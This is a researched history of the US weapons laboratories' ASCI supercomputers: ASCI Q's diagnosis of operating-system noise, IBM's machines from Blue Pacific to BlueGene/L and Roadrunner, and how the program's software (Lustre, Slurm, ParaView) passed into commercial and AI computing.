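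On June 25, 2001, eleven months after the contract date, Compaq announced that it would phase out Alpha. It would move all its 64-bit servers to Intel's Itanium chip by 2004 and release only one more generation of Alpha. It would also license the technology to Intel, which would offer jobs to several hundred of Compaq's engineers, according to the companies' announcement, published by Intel (2001). Compaq's chief executive said the decision was best for customers, but eWeek's *So Long Alpha, Hello Itanium* (2001) reported that a senior executive admitted the need to cut costs had contributed.

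Compaq told its main supercomputer customers shortly before the announcement. Ty Rabe, who ran its technical computing business, promised that Compaq would build their systems with Alpha chips, as the contracts specified, and support them for as long as customers used them. *Compaq dumps Alpha, consolidates on Itanium processor* (Daukantas, 2001) named Q as one of the projects affected.

The department had paid for very little of Q by then. The Department of Energy's *Exhibit 300* (2008), a business case for the machine, lists a price and date for each step of the contract. The steps dated before Compaq's announcement add up to $5.5 million of the $163 million total. Leaving the contract would have wasted little money, but another 21-month selection would have lasted until about March 2003. By that time, Los Alamos had already used Q for work due in December 2002.

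The payment terms also gave the laboratory some protection. About $92 million of the $163 million was for passing tests, giving demonstrations and final acceptance, and the rest was for deliveries, upgrades and support staff. By May 2002 Compaq had become part of Hewlett-Packard (HP). The terms continued to apply, and at least three-quarters of Q's 2,048 nodes were still to come.

### Two-thirds of a machine

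Q never reached 30 teraflops. The fact sheet of May 2002 still gave that figure. *The ASCI Q System at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (Morrison, 2003), a set of slides from April 2003, gave a planned total of 20.48 teraflops from 8,192 processors. The total fell because the later version had about a third fewer processors; each was rated at 2.5 gigaflops in both versions.

It is unclear why the last third was dropped. The end of Alpha and the merger may be why, but HP did deliver two-thirds of the machine with the original type of chip. The government also paid less than the $215 million that the fact sheet gives for the larger machine. The final total was $178.6 million, including $15.6 million for maintenance. Los Alamos got more memory than first announced, 22 terabytes instead of 12.

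The schedule is harder to judge. The business case shows every step finished on the planned day at the planned cost, most likely because officials had revised the plan to match events. It gives February 2003 as the acceptance date for Q's second half, about a year after the whole machine was supposed to be running. But Morrison described Q as ahead of schedule for its weapons work, because Los Alamos had used the first half of the machine for a simulation milestone due in December 2002. The simulation took about 78 days, and Morrison estimated that Blue Mountain would have needed more than 430.

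Scientists could use the second half for unclassified research while technicians were still testing it. From November 2002 to January 2003, they ran what Morrison called the first million-atom simulation in biology and modeled the asteroid impact associated with the dinosaurs' extinction. Los Alamos then moved that half to classified work.

### The missing performance

Q's users were delighted with its speed, but three computer scientists at Los Alamos found that one important program was running at about half the speed it should (Petrini, Kerbyson and Pakin, 2003, *The Case of the Missing Supercomputer Performance*).

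The program was SAGE, about 150,000 lines of code that simulate the flow of compressible fluids. The laboratory had a mathematical model that predicted SAGE's speed from the speed of a single processor and of the network. On other large machines, including all the earlier ASCI ones, the prediction was usually within 10 percent. On Q, with 4,096 processors, each cycle of the calculation took twice as long as predicted. The problem had not shown up on the Linpack test, where Q reached 68 percent of its peak speed, a normal result for such a machine.

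To test whether the model was wrong, the researchers varied the number of processors that SAGE used on each node. The measurements matched the model when SAGE used one, two or three of the four processors, and the gap appeared only when it used all four. On more than 256 nodes, SAGE got more work done with three processors per node than with four. Cycle times also varied from 0.7 seconds to more than 3 seconds for the same amount of work.

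Most of the extra time went into an operation called allreduce, in which every processor contributes a number and all of them receive the combined result, such as a sum. SAGE spent more than half its time on allreduce. The researchers changed how processors waited for messages and made allreduce seven times faster, which should have improved SAGE's performance by 78 percent but made almost no difference. They concluded that the problem was inside the nodes, not in the network or the communication software.

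The researchers now suspected the operating system. Each node ran background programs that monitored the hardware, managed files and checked on other nodes. These programs could run on a spare processor if SAGE left one free, but they had to interrupt SAGE if it used all four. But when the researchers gave every processor 1,000 seconds of work on its own, none lost more than 2.5 percent of its time. This seemed far too little to double SAGE's running time.

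A finer version of the test resolved the contradiction. The researchers divided the 1,000 seconds into a million steps of one millisecond, timed each step and added up the delays on each node. The delays followed a pattern that repeated every 32 nodes. All nodes had some interruptions, but three in each group of 32 had more because they also managed the group. One of the three stopped for about a third of a second every minute. The researchers traced most of the interruptions to particular programs by their length and timing.

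### How a short interruption delays every processor

SAGE's processors often have to wait for one another, so each step takes as long as the slowest processor needs. The kernel, the core of Q's operating system, interrupted every node for 0.64 milliseconds every 125 milliseconds, or about 0.5 percent of the time. Suppose a program computes for one millisecond, waits for all nodes to finish, and then starts the next step.

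1. On any one node, the chance that an interruption begins during a given step is 1 in 125, or 0.8 percent.
2. If the interruptions come at unrelated times on different nodes, the chance that all 1,024 nodes in half of Q escape is 0.992 multiplied by itself 1,024 times, or about 0.03 percent.
3. At least one node is therefore late in practically every step, and the others wait for it. The step takes 1.64 milliseconds instead of 1.

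An interruption that takes up 0.5 percent of each node's time thus makes the program take 64 percent longer. On 32 nodes, the same interruption would delay only about 23 percent of the steps and add 15 percent to the running time, so nobody testing a small part of Q would have seen the full problem. The example leaves out the longer interruptions. Petrini and colleagues give an extreme case in which one of 4,096 processors, a different one each time, stops for 100 milliseconds in every step, and the program runs about 100 times slower.

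The interruptions that did the most harm varied with how often a program's processors had to wait for one another. In a test program that synchronized constantly, the short kernel interruptions caused 66 percent of the loss. When processors computed for five milliseconds between synchronizations, the long, rare interruptions on the managing nodes caused 52 percent of the loss. Linpack communicates so seldom that the interruptions hardly affect it.

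### What the fix achieved

In January 2003 the researchers removed about ten background programs from all nodes, made a monitoring program run half as often and moved several management programs onto one node in each group of 32. They then ran SAGE without two of the managing nodes in each group, which left 7,680 processors.

| SAGE on the full machine | Processors used | Million cell updates per second | Gain |
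|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fix (extrapolated) | 8,192 | 69.1 | |
| One processor per node left idle | 6,144 | 129.3 | 1.87 times |
| After the fix, average | 7,680 | 120.6 | 1.75 times |
| After the fix, best cycle | 7,680 | 152.5 | 2.21 times |
| Model's prediction | 8,192 | 178.4 | 2.58 times |

Petrini and colleagues improved SAGE's performance by an average of 75 percent, slightly less than the gain from leaving a quarter of the processors idle. Their claim to have doubled performance is true only of the best cycles. The starting figure is an estimate, because the researchers had measured the original problem on only half of the machine.

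Even so, 75 percent is a large gain for a program that nobody had to change or recompile. At the price the department paid for Q, 75 percent more hardware would have cost about $120 million. Programs that seldom synchronize would have gained only a few percent.

### What Los Alamos could and could not repair

Sandia had largely avoided this problem with the tiny operating system on ASCI Red's compute nodes. Q's nodes ran HP's full commercial Unix, designed for workstations and servers, where a brief pause on one processor does little harm. Los Alamos had bought a standard commercial product, as ASCI's planners intended, and its own specialists then had to find out which parts did not suit a machine with 8,192 processors.

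The payment terms could not have replaced those specialists. A test protects the buyer only from faults it can detect, and Q's results on Linpack and other benchmarks had looked normal. Los Alamos found the fault because it had its own prediction of how fast SAGE should run.

The Los Alamos staff confirmed the diagnosis in tests with HP, but they could not remove two regular kernel interruptions, including the one in the example above, without substantial changes to HP's software. They also could not keep Alpha in production.

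The end of Alpha did less damage to Q than it might have. Q ran until September 30, 2007, more than six years after Compaq's announcement, and in 2006 it completed 5,000 simulations, according to the Department of Energy. SAGE used a standard programming language and a standard method of passing messages, and it had already run on other companies' machines. Q mainly lost the kind of upgrade path that ASCI Red had kept after Intel's exit, because only one more generation of Alpha was planned.

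SGI and Compaq exposed Los Alamos to different risks. SGI was weakening financially, which a careful buyer can look for in a supplier's accounts. Compaq was one of the world's largest companies and had passed a review of its business strength less than a year before it gave up Alpha. Such a review could not rule out a change in product plans, and dropping an expensive product may even help a company stay solvent. A laboratory can't make a supplier continue a product line, but it can reduce this risk by writing software that runs on several kinds of machine.

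The researchers' methods were useful beyond Q. Their study won a best paper award at the Supercomputing 2003 conference, and the Defense Department chose Los Alamos to help design future machines, according to R&D World's *U.S. Defense Department Chooses Los Alamos to Help Design Supercomputers*.

Los Alamos also began to buy computers that depended less on one company's designs. In 2003 it ordered Lightning, a cluster with AMD processors and the open-source operating system Linux, from Linux NetworX. The laboratory planned to assemble later clusters itself. Its staff could change the Linux kernel, and Petrini and colleagues had already written a prototype addition that made background tasks run on all nodes at the same moment, so that a program would lose that time only once.

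## IBM's machines for Livermore and Los Alamos, from Blue Pacific to Roadrunner

IBM kept supplying Livermore long after Intel, SGI and Compaq had dropped out, though few people there were keen on the company at first. When the department decided in 1996 to buy both ASCI Blue designs, Los Alamos asked to choose first and took SGI's. At a short meeting in Livermore, only Dave Cooper, the head of computing, argued strongly for IBM, mainly because of its commitment and financial strength. His colleagues thought both designs were very risky. Over the next 20 years, Livermore did more than $1 billion of business with IBM.

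McCoy, Clouse and Neely tell this story in *Reflections on Notable Events in High Performance Computing at LLNL Since 1995*, Livermore's own history. All three ran the laboratory's weapons computing program, and Michel McCoy attended that meeting and many later ones with IBM. They are well informed and frank about breakdowns, but they are describing their own decisions.

### Blue Pacific

IBM won a $93 million contract in July 1996, according to Nextgov's *IBM snares $93M ASCI pact for machine at Livermore* (1996). It planned to use its most advanced node, which was still in development, but soon fell behind schedule. The department had promised Congress quick results and did not want to admit a delay so early in the program, so IBM and Livermore switched to an older, weaker node with four PowerPC processors.

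With the slower processors, even IBM's largest network switch could not connect enough nodes to reach 3 teraflops, so IBM built three computers of about 1.3 teraflops each and joined them through gateway nodes. These links were fast enough for Linpack but too slow for a weapons calculation that used all three computers. Livermore could accept this because its first ASCI milestone required only 1,000 processors, about half the number in one computer.

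Blue Pacific had 5,856 processors and a peak speed of 3.88 teraflops. *Blue Pacific adds power to Energy supercomputing* (Daukantas, 1999) gives the price as $94 million. The machine reached 2.14 teraflops on Linpack, making it the second-fastest computer in the world, after the upgraded ASCI Red. Its peak speed was higher than Livermore had ordered, but its design kept the laboratory's most demanding programs from fully using that speed.

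### ASCI White

The Blue Pacific contract included an option for a second computer of about 10 teraflops. Dave Nowak, who led Livermore's part of ASCI, had asked for it so that the department could buy the next machine without another competition or an argument over which laboratory would get it. The department took up the option in February 1998 for $85 million, according to Nextgov's *Energy, IBM sign $85M pact for world's fastest computer* (1998). The price later rose to $110 million to cover two years of maintenance and extra memory and disks, according to Route Fifty's *Lab's speedster paces at a rate of 12.3 TFLOPS* (2000).

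ASCI White had 8,192 processors in 512 nodes. These nodes were a later version of the one that had not been ready for Blue Pacific. The machine's peak speed was 12.3 teraflops. TOP500's *No. 1 system from November 2000 to November 2001* gives its Linpack speed as 4.9 teraflops at first and 7.2 by June 2001.

After IBM installed White, its nodes began to fail at random, which kept long calculations from finishing. Livermore refused to accept the machine. IBM's engineers spent weeks tracing the fault to the interposers, small connectors that pass signals between circuit boards, and several quick repairs failed. An IBM executive vice president then flew to Livermore and announced that IBM would replace every interposer at its own expense, which required its engineers to take apart all 512 nodes.

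IBM had a strong reason to do this, because a computer worth about $100 million stayed on its books until Livermore accepted it. But it also had to be able to fund the repair. White's price was higher than Cray's shareholders' equity at the end of 2002, and a company of Cray's size might not have survived the same fault. This case seems to support Cooper's argument for choosing a financially strong supplier.

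White began classified work in August 2001. IBM spoke openly about the machine's purpose. Government Executive's *Energy debuts world’s fastest supercomputer* (2001) quotes Surjit Chana, an IBM vice president, saying it was meant to help keep the nuclear stockpile safe and reliable.

### One contract for two machines

White lost first place in June 2002 to the Earth Simulator, a Japanese computer for climate and earthquake research that was about five times as fast on Linpack. The Earth Simulator used custom vector processors, which ASCI had abandoned. Critics in Washington accused ASCI of losing America's lead, and a Senate staff member spent a day at Livermore questioning the managers.

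McCoy and colleagues complain that the critics ignored "obvious and compelling" explanations about cost and energy efficiency, but their own figures do not support the complaint. They put the Earth Simulator's cost at about $600 million including its building, or roughly $17 million per teraflops on Linpack, while White cost $15 million per teraflops without a building. Larzelere puts the Earth Simulator's cost at $350 million, which would make it much cheaper per teraflops than White. The Earth Simulator also used less electricity per teraflops. White was the older machine, which explains some of the difference, but commodity processors had no clear advantage in this comparison.

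Livermore was already planning the 100-teraflops computer, which it called Purple. Department headquarters had set a budget of $290 million by extrapolating from the price of ASCI Q at Los Alamos. About a year later, Livermore's managers estimated that they could spare $60 million of that for an experimental IBM design, BlueGene/L. At McCoy's suggestion, the request for bids invited companies to offer any other compelling technology along with their main proposal. IBM offered BlueGene/L, which Livermore had been paying it to develop since November 2001.

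In November 2002 Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham announced that IBM would build Purple and BlueGene/L for a total of $290 million. Purple would have a peak speed of 100 teraflops and BlueGene/L 360, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *DOE announces ASCI contract* (2002).

Livermore had now twice bought an extra machine from IBM without a separate competition, which saved time but removed one check on the price. Thunder, a Linux cluster that Livermore's staff had assembled from several companies' parts for unclassified research, provided another. It cost less than $20 million and ranked second in the world in June 2004. Mark Seager, Livermore's chief computer architect, calculated that a cluster four times as large would have a peak of about 90 teraflops and cost around $80 million. That made it hard to justify paying IBM about $230 million for Purple, especially with the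 program's budget under pressure.

Purple's original design also included features the laboratory did not need. Datamation's *IBM Inks $290M Supercomputer Contract* describes 196 large servers with 64 processors each, 12,544 in total. IBM had designed such servers for businesses that could not risk losing a transaction, whereas a scientist can usually restart a failed simulation. Livermore and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which also wanted to buy an IBM computer, worked with IBM's chip designers on a cheaper node with eight processors.

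After the renegotiation, Purple cost less than $150 million. It had 12,288 processors, with a peak speed of 92.8 teraflops and a Linpack speed of 75.3 teraflops. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that it fell short of the 100 teraflops ASCI had promised, and say Livermore could have paid for the last 7 only by cutting other weapons work. Larzelere, however, writes that Purple delivered the promised 100 teraflops. The redesign also moved the planned demonstration from December 2004 to June 2005.

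When Livermore's director visited IBM, its executives told him they were unhappy that the laboratory had used the budget for one computer to buy two. Sandia could dictate terms to Cray because Cray needed the order. IBM needed Livermore's money much less, but Livermore got its discount by showing that it could build something similar without IBM.

### Where BlueGene/L came from

In December 1999, IBM announced a five-year, $100 million research project called Blue Gene. The company planned to build a one-petaflops (1,000-teraflops) computer, mainly to study how proteins fold into their working shapes. The machine would have about a million simple processors, each capable of one gigaflops.

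Seager and Nowak came across a related design when they visited IBM's Watson research center in New York to look at network technology. The two histories disagree about which design it was and when the visit took place. McCoy and colleagues say the visit was in 2001 and the design was the protein-folding one. Larzelere, who interviewed Seager, says the visit was in 2000 and the design was for a Columbia University computer that would do only quantum chromodynamics, the physics of the force that holds quarks together.

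Larzelere's date is more plausible, because an outside panel was already reviewing the proposal at the end of February 2001. The hardware also fits his version better, since the 1999 plan put 25 processors on a chip and BlueGene/L had two. The machine took its name from IBM's biology project, but physics probably influenced its design more than biology did.

According to both histories, Seager wanted the whole computer, not just its network. Alan Gara, who became Blue Gene's chief architect at IBM, was already considering a more general version. Other laboratories and officials doubted that anyone could program tens of thousands of processors. The six-member review panel strongly supported further research but advised Livermore to aim to get applications working early rather than rush to install the full machine.

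The contract for the full machine was difficult to negotiate because the design was unfinished. Seager wanted guaranteed performance, but IBM's lawyers would not sign. Nowak suggested setting targets first and turning them into firm requirements once they knew more. Livermore would pay for a small test system, and the two sides would measure its performance and hold a "go/no-go" meeting. If they could not agree, they would part without owing each other anything.

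Sandia's contract for ASCI Red had put the risk of failure mainly on Intel. Livermore took on more of the risk than Sandia had, in return for a chance to stop before it had spent most of the money. Livermore used this type of contract again for its later experimental machines.

### Many slow processors

Livermore's managers were worried about electricity. Each ASCI computer used more than the last, and a machine several times faster than Purple would be very expensive to run with the same type of processor. BlueGene/L was meant to avoid this expense by using slower processors. A processor's power consumption generally rises faster than its speed, so two slow processors can do the same work as a fast one with less electricity if the program divides neatly between them.

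Each BlueGene/L chip combined two PowerPC processors, some fast memory and the connections to five networks. It did the work of up to 50 chips in an ordinary desktop computer, which left fewer parts to fail. Each processor peaked at 2.8 gigaflops, compared with about 7.6 for each of Purple's, but gave off so little heat that IBM could fit 1,024 chips in an air-cooled cabinet. The full machine had 64 cabinets, with 65,536 chips and 131,072 processors.

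Three of the networks were for calculations:

- A three-dimensional grid, with its opposite edges joined, connected each chip to its neighbors. This suited simulations that divide a material into blocks, because each block mostly exchanges data with the blocks next to it.
- A tree-shaped network collected data from all the chips or distributed data to them.
- A third network kept the processors in step.

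The last two sped up the kind of operation that had slowed the SAGE program so much on ASCI Q. BlueGene/L also avoided Q's background interruptions. The chips that did the calculations ran a minimal operating system like ASCI Red's, although the 2002 announcement had described 130,000 processors running Linux.

BlueGene/L was designed to use less than one megawatt. Purple used about four and had roughly a quarter of BlueGene/L's peak speed. But BlueGene/L had very little memory, half a gigabyte per chip or about 33 terabytes in all. The request for bids on Purple required at least half a byte of memory for every flops of peak speed, and BlueGene/L had about 0.09 bytes, less than a fifth of that.

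BlueGene/L could not replace Purple, which Livermore bought to simulate complete weapons. Livermore justified BlueGene/L as a cheap way to study materials, which would free time on Purple for the weapons programs. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that BlueGene/L had little direct effect on weapons simulation. They consider the experience more valuable, because programmers had to fix software that used too much memory or broke down on very large numbers of processors.

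| Computer | Price | Processors | Peak (teraflops) | Linpack (teraflops) | Price per Linpack teraflops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Pacific | $94 million | 5,856 | 3.9 | 2.1 | $44 million |
| White | $110 million | 8,192 | 12.3 | 7.2 | $15 million |
| Purple | under $150 million | 12,288 | 92.8 | 75.3 | under $2 million |
| BlueGene/L | about $60 million | 131,072 | 360 | 280.6 | about $0.2 million |

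Much of the fall in price from Blue Pacific to Purple came from general progress in chips. The gap between Purple and BlueGene/L is more informative, because Livermore bought both from IBM under one contract. BlueGene/L cost about one-ninth as much per teraflops on Linpack, a test on which its limited memory mattered little.

IBM designed the chip and networks and built the machine. Livermore provided the first large order, money for research, and scientists who worked with IBM's engineers on the design every day for three years. IBM and Livermore also held workshops in 2003 and 2004 where programmers could prepare their software. They used emulators to run it before the full machine existed.

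### The speed records and the solidifying metal

In November 2004, the first 16 of BlueGene/L's 64 cabinets reached 70.7 teraflops on Linpack, about twice the Earth Simulator's speed. They had cost about $20 million. By October 2005 all 64 cabinets were running, and the speed had risen to 280.6 teraflops. The increase was almost exactly proportional to the number of processors, which resolved one of the early doubts about the design, at least for Linpack. An upgrade in 2007 raised the machine's peak to 596 teraflops, and it stayed in first place until June 2008.

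In the best-known early calculation, a team from Livermore and IBM led by the physicist Fred Streitz simulated molten tantalum, a heavy metal, solidifying at extreme temperature and pressure. They used molecular dynamics, in which the computer repeatedly calculates the forces on every atom and moves all the atoms a tiny distance.

As a metal solidifies, crystals form in many places and grow into one another, leaving a pattern of grains. A small simulated sample has room for only part of one grain, so its size affects the result. Streitz's team ran the simulation with larger and larger samples. Each result looked reasonable on its own, but the team needed the largest sample to show that sample size no longer distorted how the metal solidified.

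Larzelere's illustrations show samples of 64,000, 2 million and 16 million atoms. McCoy and colleagues give the largest as 16.4 billion atoms in their text but 16,384,000 in a picture label, so "billion" is almost certainly a mistake. Larzelere also mentions more than 500 million atoms, perhaps for a separate run.

The program ran at more than 100 teraflops for seven hours. No scientific application had sustained that speed before, and the team won the 2005 Gordon Bell Prize, a major award in scientific computing. Teams using BlueGene/L won again for simulations of the metal molybdenum in 2006 and of instabilities in molten metals in 2007. These prizes are evidence that the machine was useful for real science, though mostly for problems that divide easily into small pieces.

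### Other customers and the end of Blue Gene

Soon after the tantalum work, Streitz showed the results to Bernard Bigot, the high commissioner of France's atomic energy agency. Bigot told his adviser, "But this changes everything!" The agency ordered its own BlueGene/L shortly afterward. McCoy and colleagues describe a "flood of purchases" that followed but don't give a number. IBM's own BlueGene/L, at its Watson research center, ranked third in the world in November 2006.

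IBM built two more generations of Blue Gene. Argonne, a civilian laboratory of the Energy Department, bought a large Blue Gene/P, and Livermore bought a machine half that size, called Dawn, to prepare its software for the third generation, Blue Gene/Q. Argonne later bought a 10-petaflops Blue Gene/Q, and Livermore bought a 20-petaflops one named Sequoia.

Sequoia had 1.6 million processor cores and used about eight megawatts. It arrived with bent pins, which could have cost IBM tens of millions of dollars if its engineers had not found a way to repair them. Then technicians noticed reddish water in the cooling system, where paint was flaking off the pumps, and spent weeks flushing it out. Sequoia took first place in June 2012 with 16.3 petaflops on Linpack. It was good at running thousands of moderately sized simulations, but its small memory and communication overhead made it impractical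 for the largest weapons calculations.

IBM did not build a fourth generation of Blue Gene. When the laboratories asked for new designs in 2014, it offered a computer that combined its own processors with Nvidia graphics chips, which became Livermore's Sierra. By then Livermore had decided that large numbers of low-power processors were the wrong approach for its biggest problems. The end of Blue Gene therefore caused much less trouble than Compaq's decision to discontinue Alpha, which came while Los Alamos was still waiting for nearly all of its machine.

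### Roadrunner

Los Alamos chose a different experimental IBM design, partly because of BlueGene/L's success. In 2008 this machine, Roadrunner, became the first computer to sustain a petaflops. Its ordinary processors ran the program and passed the heaviest arithmetic to accelerators, which were chips from Sony, Toshiba and IBM related to the processor in Sony's PlayStation 3 game console.

The accelerators had separate memory, so programmers had to write instructions for copying data to them and copying the results back. If an accelerator cut a calculation from ten seconds to one but the copying took five, the whole job would take six seconds, making the program only 1.7 times faster. To do better, programmers had to reorganize the program to copy data less often.

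This was much harder than moving to Purple, which ran programs from Blue Pacific and White with little trouble. McCoy and colleagues call weapons work on Roadrunner "unsustainably taxing" and say that Los Alamos never included the code it wrote for the machine in its final products. They worked for a rival laboratory, so their criticism should be read with caution. But they also credit Roadrunner with lessons that helped Livermore use accelerators on Sierra, and with encouraging the program to keep buying riskier designs.

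BlueGene/L had also required extra programming, but much of that work was still useful on Sequoia. Roadrunner's programmers had fitted their code to an unusual chip, and the code lost most of its value when the machine was shut down. The game console market made such a chip affordable to develop, but it could not ensure that a laboratory's software for the chip would stay useful.

### What would IBM have built anyway?

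For the main line of machines, most of the technology went from IBM's commercial business to the weapons program. Blue Pacific and White were enlarged versions of the RS/6000 SP, which IBM already sold to other customers. Purple used the processors and operating system of IBM's business servers. By mid-2001 IBM had built 215 of the world's 500 fastest computers, so it would surely have continued these products without Livermore, though not in such large sizes. IBM did gain publicity. When it won the White contract, the manager of the product line told reporters that White would have 1,000 times the power of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that had beaten the world chess champion in 1997.

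Blue Gene is better evidence of spillover from the weapons program. IBM sold the second and third generations, direct successors of Livermore's machine, to civilian laboratories. Purple's eight-processor node is a smaller example, since weapons laboratory staff helped design it.

IBM's web page on Blue Gene is a poor guide to this history. It describes the first machine as a tool for biologists studying protein folding and never mentions nuclear weapons, although all three of the machine's prize-winning simulations at Livermore were about metals. It also lists the machine's speed on September 29, 2004 as 280 teraflops, which the machine did not reach until 2005. The page gives the development cost as $100 million over five years, which matches the plan announced in 1999, so the figure may be the original budget rather than what IBM spent.

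The page also says that scientists used Blue Gene computers to locate tumors and model the climate. These uses count as spillover from the weapons program if they ran on the later machines IBM sold. They do not show that the program was necessary, since researchers might have done the same work on other supercomputers.

IBM announced Blue Gene before Livermore was involved and was also designing the Columbia machine, so it would probably have built at least one specialized computer of this kind without the Energy Department. McCoy and colleagues' claim that IBM would not have considered such a major project without the department is therefore too strong. Still, Blue Gene was never part of IBM's regular product line, and an experimental computer of BlueGene/L's size needed a large buyer. Livermore's order most likely turned a research project into a general-purpose machine that others could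 buy.

IBM acknowledged some of that debt in October 2009, when it received the National Medal of Technology and Innovation for Blue Gene and a senior vice president invited Seager and McCoy to the gala in Washington.

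## Software written for the program and its later commercial use

Companies still use software that ASCI helped pay for more than 20 years ago, although Blue Gene and most of the program's other hardware are long out of production. The software includes Lustre, which stores files; Slurm, which assigns jobs to processors; and ParaView, which turns results into pictures.

### Why commodity clusters lacked software

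A company that sold the laboratories a complete supercomputer also supplied its operating system and most of the supporting software. By the late 1990s Livermore was unhappy with this arrangement. As McCoy and colleagues recall, suppliers often refused its requests for improvements or were slow to fix bugs, and its own programmers wasted time working around the bugs. In 1999 Charlie McMillan, who had helped calculate ASCI's speed target, tried Linux on his desktop computer. He urged the computing center to look into open-source software, which anyone may read, change and pass on.

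Livermore also needed cheaper computers. Most of its calculations were still two-dimensional and did not need a machine like White, but running them there delayed the large jobs that did. Clusters built from commodity parts could run these smaller calculations instead. Linux could run each node of a cluster, but it could not divide thousands of processors among users or let every node write to the same files at high speed.

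ASCI was not paying for clusters of this kind, so Livermore used a separate laboratory fund to buy them for unclassified research. ASCI did pay for the software, partly through PathForward, which funded companies to develop technology they would not otherwise have produced in time or at the necessary scale. One of the clusters, the 1,152-node MCR, ranked third among the world's supercomputers in June 2003. It let Livermore test its tools on a very large machine outside the classified network, which probably made them easier to share. From 2007 the program bought clusters for all three weapons laboratories and ran Livermore's Linux software on them.

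### Lustre

Peter Braam began Lustre in 1999 as a research project at Carnegie Mellon University and founded a company, Cluster File Systems, in 2001, according to *Lustre (file system)* (2019). ASCI's PathForward money helped turn the existing project into a product, and MCR was the first computer to use Lustre for regular work.

According to *About the Lustre® File System*, Lustre keeps metadata (names, permissions and locations) and the contents of files on separate servers. A program gets a file's location from a metadata server, then reads or writes pieces of the file on many storage servers at the same time, without going through the metadata server again.

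MCR had 64 storage units that could each deliver about 70 megabytes a second, for a total of 4.48 gigabytes a second. Saving a terabyte would take about four hours on one unit but less than four minutes on all 64. Long simulations need this speed because they regularly save their state so that a hardware failure does not destroy weeks of work.

Cluster File Systems released Lustre under the GNU General Public License (GPL). Anyone may use and change GPL software, but whoever distributes a modified version must offer its source code on the same terms. Sun Microsystems bought Cluster File Systems in 2007, and Oracle acquired Lustre along with Sun in 2010. Oracle soon stopped developing it, but the license allowed others to continue. Many of the developers moved to a start-up, Whamcloud, whose team went to Intel in 2012 and to the storage company DDN in 2018. A second team passed from Xyratex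 through Seagate and Cray to Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE). According to HPE, these two teams and Lustre's users have done most of the development and testing since 2003.

In 2010, Lustre users and several suppliers also founded OpenSFS, a nonprofit that works to keep the software open, free and independent of any one supplier. OLCF, the supercomputing center at Oak Ridge, was a founding member.

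Lustre now has users in both weapons work and commercial AI. The Lustre Collective (2026), a company that longtime Lustre developers launched in November 2025, lists Livermore's El Capitan, xAI's Colossus and NVIDIA's Eos among the computers that use it. The company says eight of the world's ten fastest supercomputers ran Lustre in 2025, while the survey article *Lustre Unveiled* says six, possibly because they used different editions of the TOP500 list. Both sources say more than 60 percent of the top 100 ran it.

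No single company controls Lustre's development. Of the seven new features planned for version 2.18, DDN is working on four, HPE on two and Amazon on one. DDN is developing three of its features with The Lustre Collective, and Oak Ridge is helping with one of DDN's four.

### Slurm

Slurm started at Livermore. The laboratory had looked for an open-source program to manage jobs on its clusters and found nothing suitable, according to SchedMD, the company that two of Slurm's developers later founded. *SLURM* (Jette, Dunlap and colleagues, 2002) described a design for Linux clusters of thousands of nodes. Livermore released the first version that year, and ASCI paid for much of the work.

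SchedMD's *Overview* lists three basic functions. Slurm gives a user a set of nodes for a period of time, starts the user's program on them and monitors it, and manages the queue of jobs that are still waiting. It can also fill gaps in the schedule, a method known as backfill:

1. A cluster has 100 nodes, and a running job will occupy 60 of them for three more hours.
2. The next job in the queue needs 80 nodes, so it has to wait.
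3. A third job needs 30 nodes for two hours. Slurm can start it immediately on the 40 idle nodes, because it will finish before the 80-node job could begin.

Without backfill, 40 percent of the cluster would stand idle for three hours.

The first version of Slurm only managed resources, and Livermore used it with a separate scheduling program. Slurm's developers added basic scheduling in 2010, the year Morris Jette and Danny Auble left to found SchedMD. The company sold support and development for Slurm, which was free to download, and grew to about 40 employees. About ten years after the first release, Slurm ran on roughly 30 percent of the TOP500, and more than 100 developers from dozens of organizations had contributed to it, according to R&D World.

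AI companies later had a similar problem, because training a large model ties up thousands of processors that must work together for a long time, much as a physics simulation does. Cherney and Nellis of Reuters reported that Meta, Mistral and Anthropic use Slurm for some tasks, including parts of AI training. OpenAI uses another method, based on technology from Google. In November 2026 Microsoft's *Run Slurm on Kubernetes with Slinky* explained how customers could run Slurm on its cloud alongside Kubernetes, a system that many companies use to manage software across servers.

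NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, bought SchedMD in December 2025 and promised to keep Slurm open-source and "vendor-neutral", meaning that it would also work with other companies' hardware. Auble confirmed the sale to Slurm's users on December 15. By SchedMD's count, about 60 percent of the world's supercomputers used Slurm.

### ParaView

A large simulation can produce far more data than a scientist's desktop computer can hold. ParaView leaves the data on the supercomputer, where each processor draws an image of its own part of the data. The software combines these images, keeping whatever is nearest the viewer at each point, and sends the finished picture to the desktop. It uses the Visualization Toolkit, another open-source package, for its basic drawing methods.

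The software company Kitware developed ParaView with Jim Ahrens of Los Alamos. The three weapons laboratories gave Kitware a three-year contract in 2000 through an ASCI program called Views, and the first public version came out in October 2002. The Army Research Laboratory also paid Kitware for a separate web-based system, which contributed to the way ParaView divides tasks between the supercomputer and the desktop, according to ParaView's history page.

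Kitware released ParaView under a modified BSD license, which is less restrictive than the GPL. Other companies may build ParaView's code into closed commercial products if they keep the copyright notice.

ParaView's known users are mostly scientists and engineers. The Defense Department offers it on all its supercomputers, according to DAAC, the department's data analysis center. Los Alamos planned to use it in a public demonstration with an asteroid simulation in June 2025. ParaView runs on processors from Intel, AMD, NVIDIA and others, so a laboratory can keep it when it changes hardware suppliers. It is a good example of the program's software spreading into science, but there is much less evidence that AI companies depend on it.

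### Why the software outlasted the machines

| Tool | Early funding | License | Main developers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lustre | Carnegie Mellon project, then ASCI | GPL | DDN, HPE, The Lustre Collective and others |
| Slurm | Livermore, with ASCI money | GPL | NVIDIA, through SchedMD |
| ParaView | ASCI contract, then the Army and others | Modified BSD | Kitware, with laboratory contributors |

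The program's software outlasted its supercomputers partly because software is easy to copy and revise. Laboratories soon replace a supercomputer, but programmers can keep adapting its file system to new machines. Commercial software can disappear when its owner loses interest, but open licenses gave these tools some protection against this.

Compaq ended the Alpha chip in 2001, and Los Alamos could not have continued it because Compaq owned the design and a new chip costs a great deal to develop. When Oracle stopped work on Lustre about ten years later, Lustre's developers could take the code to another employer and continue working on it. Quadrics, whose cluster networks also received PathForward money, had no such option and closed in 2009.

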